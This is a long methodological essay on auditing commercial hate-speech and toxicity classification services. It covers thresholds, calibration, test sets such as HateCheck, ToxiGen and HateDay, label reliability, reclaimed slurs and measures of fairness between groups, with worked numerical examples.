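This may have happened in the 2024 audit. Hartmann and colleagues don't list the categories they finally used, but an appendix table headed "Hate Speech Sub-category Configurations across APIs" includes all 16 of Google's. Google's false positive rate was as high as 99 per cent for texts about Jewish and disabled people, the groups that the religion and health categories would affect most. The words that contributed most to Google's false positives included "mormon", "weapon" and "tax".

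The same mechanism would explain an unexpected result. Hartmann and colleagues expected Google's scores to be much higher for sentences about Muslims than for matching sentences about Christians, but found no large difference. If the religion category was producing the high scores, both versions would get them. This doesn't prove that the mapping caused the errors, and Google's model may also be oversensitive. Rerunning the test with only the categories for toxic, insulting and derogatory text would show how much the mapping mattered.

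*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) used the highest of OpenAI's category scores as a measure of toxicity, because OpenAI doesn't provide a toxicity score. On a set of tweets, this measure had a correlation of 0.72 with Perspective's toxicity score. But OpenAI's categories include self-harm, so a post about suicidal thoughts could get a high "toxicity" score without being rude to anyone.

Auditors also have to map a dataset's labels to the groups they compare. Shukla and colleagues report that AutoMod was better at blocking hate against men than hate against most other groups. But for DynaHate, they built the category for men from labels for gay, Asian and Black men. The result may reflect how AutoMod treats homophobia and racism, so it doesn't show that men in general are better protected.

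Shukla and colleagues also used a check that other auditors could copy. For each type of hate, they switched off the matching filter and left the others on. If the other filters still caught many of the messages, the messages probably didn't belong to that type alone. Three of the four sets of messages passed. The sexuality and gender set failed because the word list had already stopped many of its messages.

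### Perspective's threshold on ToxiGen

Even with the right concept and categories, a poor threshold can make a fairly good classifier miss most harmful texts. On ToxiGen, for example, Perspective ranked the texts fairly well but flagged only about 960 of the 3,900 hateful ones, missing three quarters of them. It also flagged 47 of the 3,900 harmless texts, so around 95 per cent of the texts it flagged were hateful.

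Its AUC was still 0.83, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If most hateful texts score around 0.3 and most harmless ones around 0.1, the ranking is good, but a threshold of 0.5 misses nearly all the hateful texts.

The AUC shows that another threshold would have been more accurate. Let J be the largest gap, at any threshold, between the share of hateful texts flagged and the share of harmless texts flagged. The AUC cannot be greater than 1 − (1 − J)²/2, so for an AUC of 0.829, J must be at least 0.415. At the auditors' threshold, the gap was only 0.246 − 0.012 = 0.234. Some other threshold would therefore have raised accuracy on this balanced set from about 62 per cent to at least 71 per cent. The published figures don't show which threshold, or how many more harmless texts it would have flagged.

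Hartmann and colleagues give 0.5 as the threshold in their analysis of individual words, and they probably used it for the error rates too. A copy of Jigsaw's guidance in ModsysML's *Google* suggests that a platform with few moderators could publish everything that scores below 0.9 and review the rest. It recommends 0.7 or 0.9 to social scientists who study harassment. If the error rates were based on 0.5, a deployer who followed Jigsaw's advice would have set a higher threshold and missed at least as much hate as Hartmann and colleagues measured.

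Researchers have used many thresholds for Perspective. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) used 0.5, treating the score as a probability of toxicity. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) used 0.75. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (2023) tested thresholds in steps of 0.1 and chose 0.6 because it gave the highest accuracy, 95 per cent, on tweets the researchers had labelled by hand.

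An auditor can reasonably choose a threshold from labelled examples, but should measure the final error rates on different examples, or the results will look too good. Accuracy can also be misleading when harmful texts are rare. If 5 per cent of comments are toxic, a classifier that never flags anything is 95 per cent accurate.

The test labels may depend on a threshold as well. SBIC gives each post an offensiveness score based on several annotators' answers. In their main test, Shukla and colleagues counted a post as hateful only if it had the maximum score of 1, meaning all its annotators agreed it was offensive. If most but not all of them found a post offensive, it counted as harmless, and blocking it counted as a false positive for AutoMod. When they lowered the cut-off to include less clear cases, AutoMod's detection rate fell further.

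### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often texts with that score are harmful. For example, 70 per cent of comments that score 0.7 should be toxic. In the copy of Jigsaw's guidance, a score of 0.9 similarly means that 9 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic.

But Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, so even if they were perfectly calibrated there, they would be too high in a forum where toxic comments are rarer. If s is the score and p is the share of toxic comments in the forum, the correct odds that a comment is toxic are s/(1 − s) × p/(1 − p). For a score of 0.9 in a forum where 1 per cent of comments are toxic, the odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 per cent.

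| Score | Half of comments toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |

This correction assumes that both toxic and harmless comments in the forum resemble their counterparts in Jigsaw's dataset. Where they don't, the auditor needs new labels. For *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020), Vidgen, Staton and colleagues collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They took 50 tweets from each 0.05-wide band of Perspective scores, 1,000 in total, and had five people label each one. Then they fitted a curve that converted scores into probabilities.

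A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only 0.2 that a tweet was toxic. Vidgen and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curve to 80 per cent of the tweets and applying it to the rest. The Brier score fell from 0.25 to 0.06. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual label (1 for toxic, 0 for not). Some of the original mismatch may have arisen because the annotators used Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity rather than the looser instructions behind its training labels.

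*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) also found that Perspective's scores were too high. Paid annotators judged fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 to be toxic. But comments with that score were more likely to be judged toxic if they came from YouTube than from other platforms, so a correction for one platform may be wrong for another.

On ToxiGen, by contrast, Perspective's scores were probably too low. About 43 per cent of the texts below the 0.5 threshold were hateful, which would be consistent with calibrated scores only if most of these texts scored just under 0.5. An auditor can't fix Perspective's scores with one general correction, because calibration depends on the texts as well as the model.

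Vidgen and colleagues believe Jigsaw normalised the scores mainly to keep 0.8 a useful threshold across model updates. This helps deployers who want to keep the same setting, but it doesn't turn the scores into probabilities for their own comments.

Calibration also matters for estimating how much abuse there is. If 50 tweets each have a 0.2 probability of being toxic, about 10 of them should be toxic, even though none would pass a threshold of 0.5. Counts above a threshold can also change a lot when the threshold changes slightly, especially for small samples. In the election study, the candidate Ivan Lewis received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7.

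Recalibration changes the scores but keeps them in the same order, so the AUC stays essentially the same. Vidgen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.899 for Perspective on tweets for which its raw scores greatly overstated the probability of toxicity.

### Which results to report

Results at the provider's default setting show what a deployer gets without changing anything. If a provider returns its own verdict, as OpenAI does, the auditor should report the error rates for that verdict. But defaults make it hard to compare services, because one provider may have chosen a more cautious setting. On ToxiGen, Amazon missed 51.9 per cent of the hate and Perspective missed 75.4 per cent, but Amazon also flagged six times as many harmless texts.

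To compare services fairly, an auditor can set each one's threshold so that it flags the same share of harmless texts, such as 1 per cent, and then compare how much hate each one misses. Ideally, the auditor sets these thresholds on one sample and tests them on another. This comparison does not show the errors that occur when deployers keep the default thresholds.

Reporting results at several thresholds lets deployers choose a balance between over-moderation and under-moderation. The range should include the provider's default, any thresholds it recommends and some lower ones, since the best threshold for implicit hate may be well below 0.5. But the same threshold can be stricter at one service than at another, so a table comparing all services at 0.7 would be misleading. Some services also offer few thresholds to choose from, such as Microsoft, whose four severity levels give only three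 useful ones (2, 4 and 6).

AUC can be used to compare how well services rank texts, but it includes thresholds that no deployer would use, such as one that flags half of all harmless comments. Two services can have the same AUC while one catches far more hate at a low FPR.

AUC can also hide unfair treatment. Suppose a classifier adds 0.2 to the score of every text that mentions Muslims. The order of those texts stays the same, so the group's AUC doesn't change. But a harmless sentence that would have scored 0.4 now scores 0.6, and a deployer with a threshold of 0.5 flags it.

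## Building the test set

An error rate depends on the test texts as well as the classifier. In the 2024 audit, Amazon's service missed 8 per cent of the toxic comments in one public dataset and 52 per cent of the hateful sentences in another. Before comparing groups, an auditor needs to know where the texts came from, who they are about and how reliable their labels are.

### Sources of test texts

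Hartmann and colleagues used four public datasets and balanced each one so that about half its texts were harmful.

| Dataset | Texts | Number used | Harmless texts Amazon flagged | Harmful texts Amazon missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | News-site comments, 48 words on average | 50,000 | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| HateXplain | Short posts from Twitter and Gab, mostly explicit | 14,000 | 44.2% | 20% |
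| SBIC | Social media posts, many with implied stereotypes | 33,000 | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| ToxiGen | Sentences by a language model, mostly implicit | 7,800 | 7.2% | 51.9% |

Natural comments contain the slang, typing errors and half-finished arguments that a deployed classifier has to handle. But hate speech datasets often contain few harmless mentions of the targeted groups. When Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain for sentences with neutral words for minority groups, 85 per cent of the matches had a hate label, which leaves an auditor few harmless examples for measuring over-moderation of those groups.

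A language model can write thousands of sentences about any group, including subtle insults that keyword searches miss. These sentences are less reliable as evidence because nobody posted them, and some of the labels in ToxiGen, a dataset of such sentences, are also machine-made. Hartmann and colleagues disagreed with or were unsure about ToxiGen's labels more often than HateXplain's.

Sentence templates give the auditor the most control. The auditor writes "I live with two [group]" once and inserts each group's name, so no group gets harder sentences than another. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) object in *Audit Me If You Can* that template tests don't resemble real use closely enough and give only a snapshot of a changing system. Templates are better suited to checking whether a classifier has one particular ability.

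### HateCheck and its successors

A functional test is a set of short texts that checks one such ability. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives a simple example in which a classifier should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza".

The best-known collection is HateCheck, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built for English. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and reviewed earlier research. From this they listed 59 abilities and kept the 29 they could test with clear-cut examples. They left out humour, for instance, because people disagree about which jokes are hateful. Eighteen of the tests contain hate, such as threats and misspelt insults, and the other 11 contain harmless texts that share words with hateful ones.

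Templates produced most of the 3,901 original cases, with equal numbers of cases for each of seven groups. Five annotators labelled each case, and at least four of them confirmed the intended label for all but 22. The team removed those 22 and every other case from the same templates, which left 3,728.

One test came from a complaint in the interviews that filters flag people who quote abuse to condemn it. Its 173 cases include "Statements like '[IDENTITY] are scum' are deeply hurtful." A classifier that reacts to "are scum" will flag the objection along with the insult. In December 2020, Perspective classified only 15.6 per cent of these cases correctly.

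Perspective correctly classified 89.5 per cent of the hateful cases and 48.2 per cent of the harmless ones. It wrongly flagged nearly every sentence like "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die". SiftNinja, another commercial service, missed 91 per cent of the hateful cases. The versions tested are now six years old, but the test cases can still be run on any English classifier.

HateCheck's overall accuracy figures need careful interpretation because 69 per cent of its cases are hateful, so a classifier that flagged everything would be 69 per cent accurate. Perspective scored 77 per cent, and two research models scored 63 and 60 per cent. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one specific weakness.

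Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the method to ten more languages in *Multilingual HateCheck*, which has 36,582 cases. Native speakers adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally. *Multilingual HateCheck* leaves out the English tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. Annotators disagreed with the intended labels more often than in English. The language experts attributed most of these disagreements to annotators not following the guidelines.

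The latest successor is *SEAHateCheck*, by Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), which adds Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They also report results for SGHateCheck, an earlier suite covering Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that are flagged). OpenAI's o3 scored between 80 and 89 per cent across the eight languages. The models they tested still did worst on texts that condemn hate.

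Language models can draft functional tests, but not reliably enough to use unchecked. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 struggled to write plausible examples of reclaimed slurs. In *SEAHateCheck*, native speakers found that only 47 per cent of machine-written Indonesian cases and 70 per cent of Thai ones tested the intended ability. Newer models may do better, but an auditor still needs native speakers to check whether they do.

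### Whom a text is about and who wrote it

To test whether a service protects Muslims from abuse or flags harmless mentions of Islam, an auditor needs texts about Muslims or Islam. Testing whether the service silences Muslims requires texts written by Muslims, including those on unrelated topics such as football. Most public datasets support only the first kind of test.

An auditor who generates sentences from templates knows which group each one is about. In natural text, annotators have to judge which group is meant, or the auditor has to search for keywords, which miss nicknames and coded terms. A dataset's labels may also not match its stated purpose. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) cites a review of 492 hate speech datasets that found discrepancies between the groups the creators had in mind, those they labelled and those that classifiers detected.

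The groups that authors belong to are much harder to establish. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) inferred Twitter users' countries by running their profile locations through Google's geocoding service. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) note that only about a quarter of users give a location, and they treat their country results as a secondary check. Researchers also can't infer race, religion or sexuality from a location. Some use dialect as a proxy for race, but many members of a group don't write in its dialect.

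Mistakes about group membership usually make the gap between two groups look smaller. Suppose a service flags 20 per cent of harmless posts by group A and 10 per cent of those by group B. If a fifth of the posts in each sample come from the other group, the auditor will measure 18 and 12 per cent, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. This assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. An auditor who identifies group A by the same words that trigger the classifier could exaggerate the gap instead.

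### Public texts and hidden training data

A model may score well on a public test set only because it was trained on the same data, as Amazon's results on Civil Comments suggested. Perspective scored equally well on Civil Comments. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw, which published the dataset, reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own held-out test. Even if Perspective was never trained on these comments, a games company can't assume it will do as well on the company's chat.

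Functional tests carry the same risk. HateCheck's cases and labels have been free to download for years, so a provider could have trained on them deliberately or picked them up while collecting text from the web. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues also used Civil Comments, but they trained the classifier under test themselves, on SBIC, so they knew what data they had used. Outside auditors of a closed service can't be sure what the provider trained on.

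If the provider names a fixed model version, the auditor can avoid texts the model trained on by using only those first posted after that version's date. OpenAI's current moderation model is dated 26 September 2024, so it can't have trained on a comment first posted in 2025. If a provider can update its model without notice, the auditor has to collect texts just before testing and record the date of each query. Newer comments may also be harder to classify because they contain new slang and mention recent events, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the model memorised the older ones.

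To separate the two explanations, an auditor can write a private set using the same instructions and groups as the public one, then run both sets through an open-weight model released before the public set appeared. Suppose the open-weight model is 80 per cent accurate on both sets, while the closed service scores 95 per cent on the public set and 82 per cent on the private one. The sets seem equally hard, so the service's 13-point drop suggests it was trained on the public texts or close copies of them. If the open-weight model's score also fell by 13 points, the private texts would probably just be harder.

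A private set is no longer fully private after the first query, because the provider has received it. Auditors who plan to repeat the audit should hold back part of the set for the next round.

### Labels as measurements

A label records what a few people thought of a text when following particular instructions, and those people can be wrong. If they are wrong more often about one group, the auditor may find a bias that the API doesn't have.

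Suppose a classifier flags 10 per cent of harmless texts and 80 per cent of hateful ones, whichever group they concern. The auditor has 1,000 texts labelled "harmless" for each of two groups. For group A, all the labels are correct, so the classifier flags 100 texts. For group B, the annotators missed some coded insults, and 100 of the 1,000 texts are hateful. The classifier flags 90 of the 900 harmless texts and 80 of the 100 hateful ones. The auditor therefore reports a false positive rate of 17 per cent for group B and 10 per cent for group A, though the classifier treats both groups identically.

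If a share e of the texts labelled harmless are really hateful, the measured false positive rate is (1 − e) × FPR + e × (1 − FNR). A classifier that caught more of the hateful texts would therefore look even more biased. If it caught all of them, the auditor would measure 19 per cent for group B.

Two members of Hartmann and colleagues' team reread a sample of apparent errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain. They judged that 13 per cent of Perspective's apparent false positives and 10 per cent of OpenAI's were hateful after all, against 2 or 3 per cent for the other services. Between 7 and 12 per cent of the apparent false negatives contained no hate, and the readers were unsure about many more. Seeing which words had influenced the classifier may have swayed them. They also reread only apparent errors, so their figures don't show how many labels in the whole dataset are wrong. To estimate that,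 people would have to relabel a random sample without seeing any scores.

High agreement between annotators can be misleading when hate is rare. In *HateDay*, all three annotators chose the same label for 93.4 per cent of tweets. But under 2 per cent of the tweets were hateful, so the annotators could have disagreed about most of the hateful tweets and still reached 93.4 per cent.

Removing disputed texts makes the labels cleaner but the test easier. Hartmann and colleagues measured overall performance on Civil Comments and ToxiGen using only texts on which all annotators agreed, but a deployer also has to decide what to do with disputed texts.

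### Reclaimed slurs

Some texts have no single right label, even for careful annotators. For example, members of a group sometimes use a slur for their own group among themselves, with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audits how nine systems classify such posts.

The 300 posts came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026). Each contains the n-word, the f-word or the b-word, which are slurs against Black people, gay people and women respectively. For each slur, six to nine members of the targeted community labelled 100 posts. They had to assume that the post's author was also a member and say whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither.

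The annotators rarely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.05 for the n-word, 0.07 for the f-word and 0.18 for the b-word. One post said that women wanted "a lemonade moment". One reader thought it was about Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense.

Annotators' judgments also depended on who they thought had written the post. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's score for each post with the share of annotators who wanted a moderation model to report it as hate speech. For posts containing the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 when annotators thought the author was Black and 0.14 when they thought the author was not. Perspective receives only the text, so it gives the post the same score in both cases.

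Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. They compared these with four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama) and with Perspective. They used the annotators' majority vote as the correct answer. By that vote, about 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed and the rest were derogatory.

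The audit had five layers, beginning with the systems' written policies. Llama Guard's policy prohibits content that demeans or dehumanises people, which shouldn't cover friendly use of a slur. ShieldGemma's policy lists racial slurs as a violation. WildGuard's documentation lists hate speech without defining it, and the model's output doesn't show which category a text violated.

The second layer compared the systems' decisions with the majority vote. Cohen's kappa, which also measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its makers designed it to screen requests to chatbots.

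In the third layer, Chance and Chang examined the reasons that some models gave. These reasons covered in detail how slurs harm people, but included less about how communities use them. In the fourth layer, Chance and Chang compared the three slurs. The systems generally did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, and the researchers conclude that the systems serve Black users worst.

The annotators' disagreement weakens that conclusion. When Chance, Pattichis and colleagues merged pride and camaraderie into a single "reclaimed" label, alpha for the n-word was −0.025, meaning that annotators agreed slightly less than expected by chance. A majority vote among people who agree so little may be mostly noise, in which case even a very good classifier would have a kappa near zero. The n-word result may therefore reflect the quality of the labels as much as the performance of the systems.

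In the last layer, Chance and Chang tested whether definitions help by adding explanations of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. F1 for reclaimed posts rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and omni-moderation, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. The models also began to repeat words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie", whichever label they assigned. Chance and Chang left out WildGuard and Llama Guard because their output formats were fixed.

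The improvements are hard to interpret. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but labelling every post as reclaimed would score about 0.74. Its estimated probability of a violation fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it had partly just become more lenient. The annotators had assumed that the author belonged to the community. Only the longer prompt told the language models to do the same, which may explain some of their gain.

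Chance and Chang report that omni-moderation returned labels and written reasons, but OpenAI's documented moderation endpoint returns only scores and flags. Its hate and harassment scores, which were often high for reclaimed posts, are usable evidence about the service, but the reported effect of definitions on it is not. All the language models in the audit date from around 2024, so newer ones may classify such posts more accurately.

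When annotators disagree this much, a single error rate would hide the disagreement. An auditor can instead report the share of annotators who would remove each post, separately for each supposed author, and compare the API's scores with those shares.

### From a balanced test set to real traffic

*HateDay* shows how much a benchmark can differ from an ordinary day online. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues drew random samples of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, all from 21 September 2022. On average, 0.7 per cent were hateful. For English, Perspective's average precision (a summary of precision over all levels of recall) was 95.1 per cent on HateCheck, 58.9 per cent on existing research datasets and 10.1 per cent on the random tweets.

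Much of that drop occurs because hateful texts are far rarer in *HateDay* than in HateCheck. A classifier that ranked texts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful texts, which is 69 per cent in HateCheck and under 2 per cent in *HateDay*. Perspective therefore still ranked real tweets far better than chance, but most of the tweets it flagged would not have been hateful.

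The mix of harmless texts matters too. Tweets that were offensive without being hateful were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country, and they caused many of the false positives. An auditor should therefore reweight each kind of harmless text separately. Suppose a classifier flags 80 per cent of hateful texts, 30 per cent of offensive ones and 1 per cent of neutral ones:

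| Kind of text | Test set | Flagged | Real traffic | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 1,000 | 800 | 100 | 80 |
| Offensive, not hateful | 500 | 150 | 900 | 270 |
| Neutral | 500 | 5 | 9,000 | 90 |

In the balanced test set, the classifier flags 155 of 1,000 harmless texts, a false positive rate (FPR) of 15.5 per cent, and 84 per cent of the texts it flags are hateful. In real traffic, it flags 360 of 9,900 harmless texts, an FPR of 3.6 per cent, but 80 of the 440 flagged texts are hateful, so precision falls to 18 per cent. Adjusting for the rarity of hate but keeping the test set's FPR would have given a precision of about 5 per cent.

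The calculation assumes that texts of each kind in the test set resemble those in the traffic, and that both sets of labels follow the same definition. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day as *HateDay* and estimated that 0.29 per cent were hateful. They used Twitter's policy, whereas *HateDay* also counted attacks on political groups, which made up as much as 66 per cent of the hateful tweets in German. An auditor who combined the share of hate from one study with the error rates from the other would get the wrong answer.

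A random sample alone is an inefficient way to measure missed hate because, at a rate of 0.7 per cent, 20,000 tweets contain only about 140 hateful ones, spread over many groups. It is more efficient to use a random sample to estimate how common each kind of text is, and a larger collection of hateful and offensive texts to measure how often the service flags each kind.

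## Measuring differences between groups

In 2017, Perspective gave the sentence "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87 per cent and gave "I am a man" a very low one. *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) credited the discovery to the technology site Engadget. A person familiar with Jigsaw told Roberts that comments containing such phrases often also contained swear words, so the model had learned to associate the phrases with abuse.

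The two sentences differ in several words, so the scores don't show whether "gay", "black" or "woman" mattered most. Two sentences also can't show how often the problem affects real comments. For that, an auditor needs many texts about each group and a way to express the difference as a number. Auditors can calculate this number in several ways, two of which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier.

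### Flagged shares, error rates and rankings

Suppose an auditor has 100 comments about group A, of which 40 are harmful, and 100 about group B, of which 10 are harmful. The auditor runs them through two classifiers, X and Y, which give the same results for group A but not for group B:

| | Harmful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | All comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, X and Y | 32 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 38% |
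| Group B, X | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 17% |
| Group B, Y | 8 of 10 | 30 of 90 | 38% |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups A and B in the share of texts flagged, regardless of their labels: P(flagged | A) − P(flagged | B). It is 38 − 17 = 21 percentage points for X and zero for Y.

Equalised odds instead requires both groups to have the same FPR and the same FNR, which means that P(flagged | harmless, A) = P(flagged | harmless, B) and P(flagged | harmful, A) = P(flagged | harmful, B). X satisfies it, because it flags 10 per cent of harmless comments and 80 per cent of harmful ones for both groups. Y does not, because its FPR is 10 per cent for group A and 33 per cent for group B.

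So X is unfair by demographic parity and fair by equalised odds, and Y is the reverse. Even a flawless classifier would have a demographic parity gap of 30 points here, because it would flag 40 comments about group A and 10 about group B. When the groups differ in how much of their text is harmful, a classifier has to make mistakes to bring the gap to zero.

Demographic parity is useful when the auditor knows that the groups' texts are equally harmful, as with sentence templates. It also needs no labels, which helps when annotators can't agree on them. Equalised odds is better for real comments if the labels are about equally reliable for each group.

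To measure conditional statistical parity, the auditor picks a factor that could justify flagging a text, such as a swear word, and compares only texts that share it. The gap is P(flagged | factor, A) − P(flagged | factor, B). Suppose 50 of the comments about group A and 20 of those about group B contain a swear word, and X flags 30 and 12 of them. That is 60 per cent of each, so the gap is zero. Among the comments without swear words, X flags 8 of 50 and 5 of 80, a gap of about 10 points. An auditor who reported only the first comparison would miss this. The choice of factor can also hide bias. If the list of swear words includes slurs that a group has reclaimed, flagging those posts counts as justified.

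Group-wise AUC is the probability that a harmful text about a group scores higher than a harmless text about the same group. Suppose the harmful texts about group A score 0.8 and 0.7, and the harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.5. For group B, the harmful texts score 0.55 and 0.45, and the harmless ones score 0.2 and 0.1. Both groups have a perfect AUC of 1, but at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags every harmless text about group A and none about group B.

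The problem shows when the groups are mixed, because 13 of the 16 pairs of one harmful and one harmless text are now in the right order, an AUC of 0.81. Hartmann and colleagues used a version of this called the pinned AUC, in which half the texts are about the group and half are a random sample of the whole dataset.

A pinned AUC falls whether a classifier scores a group's texts too high or too low. To find out which, an auditor can compare harmless texts about group A with harmful texts about group B, and then harmful texts about group A with harmless texts about group B. In the example, the harmful text scores higher in only 1 of 4 pairs in the first comparison but in all 4 in the second, so the texts about group A score too high.

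### Group results from the 2024 audit

Hartmann and colleagues compared the five services' results for eight groups. They ran these comparisons in March and April 2024 and again in June and July, with consistent results. The overall error rates on two of the datasets show how much the kind of text matters:

| Service | ToxiGen FPR | ToxiGen FNR | HateXplain FPR | HateXplain FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
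| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | about 3% | about 56% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

The OpenAI figures for ToxiGen are a reconstruction, because the error rates printed in *Lost in Moderation* do not fit the printed accuracy of 70.3 per cent. The first version of the audit, by Hartmann and colleagues, has an FPR of 33.2 per cent and an FNR of 56.0 per cent, which do not fit that accuracy either. But an FPR of 3.3 per cent with the same FNR reproduces both the accuracy and the F1 score of 68.1 per cent, so a misplaced decimal point is the most likely explanation. OpenAI's service also missed 53.4 per cent of the hateful texts in SBIC, the other dataset with much implicit hate.

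The pinned AUCs for ToxiGen show how the services ranked texts about each group:

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Black | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Disabled | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Female | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Jewish | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
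| Latinx | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Muslim | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The average AUC across the five services is lowest for LGBTQIA+ people on ToxiGen (0.67) and Civil Comments (0.73), but highest for them on HateXplain (0.86), so a ranking of groups from one dataset may not hold on another. Hartmann and colleagues write that the services were most accurate for women, followed by Black people. Their figures support this for women on ToxiGen, but on Civil Comments the average for Black people is the second lowest of the eight groups.

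The HateXplain group results are also less certain, because the published sample sizes conflict. The sample size is 14,000 texts in the main results, 1,748 in the caption of the group table and 50,000 in an appendix. The error rates and accuracy figures are also consistent only if about 59 per cent of the texts were hateful, but Hartmann and colleagues describe the dataset as balanced.

Google's API flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the texts were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.49, so a different threshold would probably not have helped much. Irrelevant categories such as religion could produce this pattern, but Hartmann and colleagues say the over-moderation persisted when they tried different combinations of Google's categories. In the first version of their paper, they added that they could not entirely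 rule out a mistake of their own.

Under-moderation affected other groups. Most services often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's was particularly bad at detecting hate against Asian and Latinx people. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that training datasets contain too few examples of hate against these groups.

All these comparisons assume that the texts about each group are equally hard to classify. If the texts about Jewish people contain more borderline cases than those about women, even a fair classifier will make more mistakes on them.

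### Swapping the group and keeping the sentence

An identity-term swap avoids this problem by using the same sentences for every group. In their second experiment, Hartmann and colleagues made 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one, such as "gay" with "straight", "Muslim" with "Christian" and "woman" with "man". They took a sentence containing a marginalised term, replaced that term with its dominant counterpart and scored both versions. They subtracted the marginalised version's score from the dominant version's, so a negative difference means the marginalised term raised the score. They then averaged the differences for each group and service, separately for toxic and harmless sentences.

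They illustrate the calculation with scores averaged over the services:

| Marginalised version | Score | Dominant version | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Muslim is fun | 0.42 | Being Christian is fun | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Being LGBTQIA+ is fun | 0.31 | Being straight is fun | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Being Asian is fun | 0.21 | Being White is fun | 0.33 | +0.12 |

One set of sentences, averaging five words each, came from templates that Jigsaw researchers published in 2018. It contained 1,514 different sentences for each of 17 marginalised terms, or 25,738 pairs. More than half the pairs were about LGBTQIA+ people, and none were about disabled people. Hartmann and colleagues made another 9,190 pairs from real posts in HateXplain. Of these, 4,140 were about Muslims, but 97 per cent of those were hateful, leaving only about 120 harmless ones. There were about 11 harmless pairs about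 Latinx people.

LGBTQIA+ people had the strongest negative difference, which appeared at every service and in both sets of sentences. The mean difference was −0.24 for the word "gay" and −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. With a difference of −0.24, a harmless sentence that scores 0.30 with "straight" would score 0.54 with "gay" and cross a threshold of 0.5. The differences for women and Black people were small, and terms for Latinx people usually scored lower than the corresponding terms for white people.

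Amazon's service had the largest differences for Muslims and Jews, but only in harmless sentences. In hateful sentences, the other words already push the score close to 1, so the group's name can add little. An auditor who averaged both kinds of sentence would understate the bias. Averages can also hide differences that cancel out, such as +0.3 on one sentence and −0.3 on another. Reporting the share of pairs in which the swap changed the decision also helps.

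The test assumes that the swap changes only the group mentioned, which is reasonable for "Being gay is great" but often false for real posts. One HateXplain post claims that Jews run the government and want to impose their values. Replacing "Jews" with "Christians" turns an antisemitic conspiracy theory into a complaint about religion in politics, so a good classifier should score the two versions differently. In another post, the swap turns an attack on the Muslim world for harming Christians into nonsense about Christians harming Christians.

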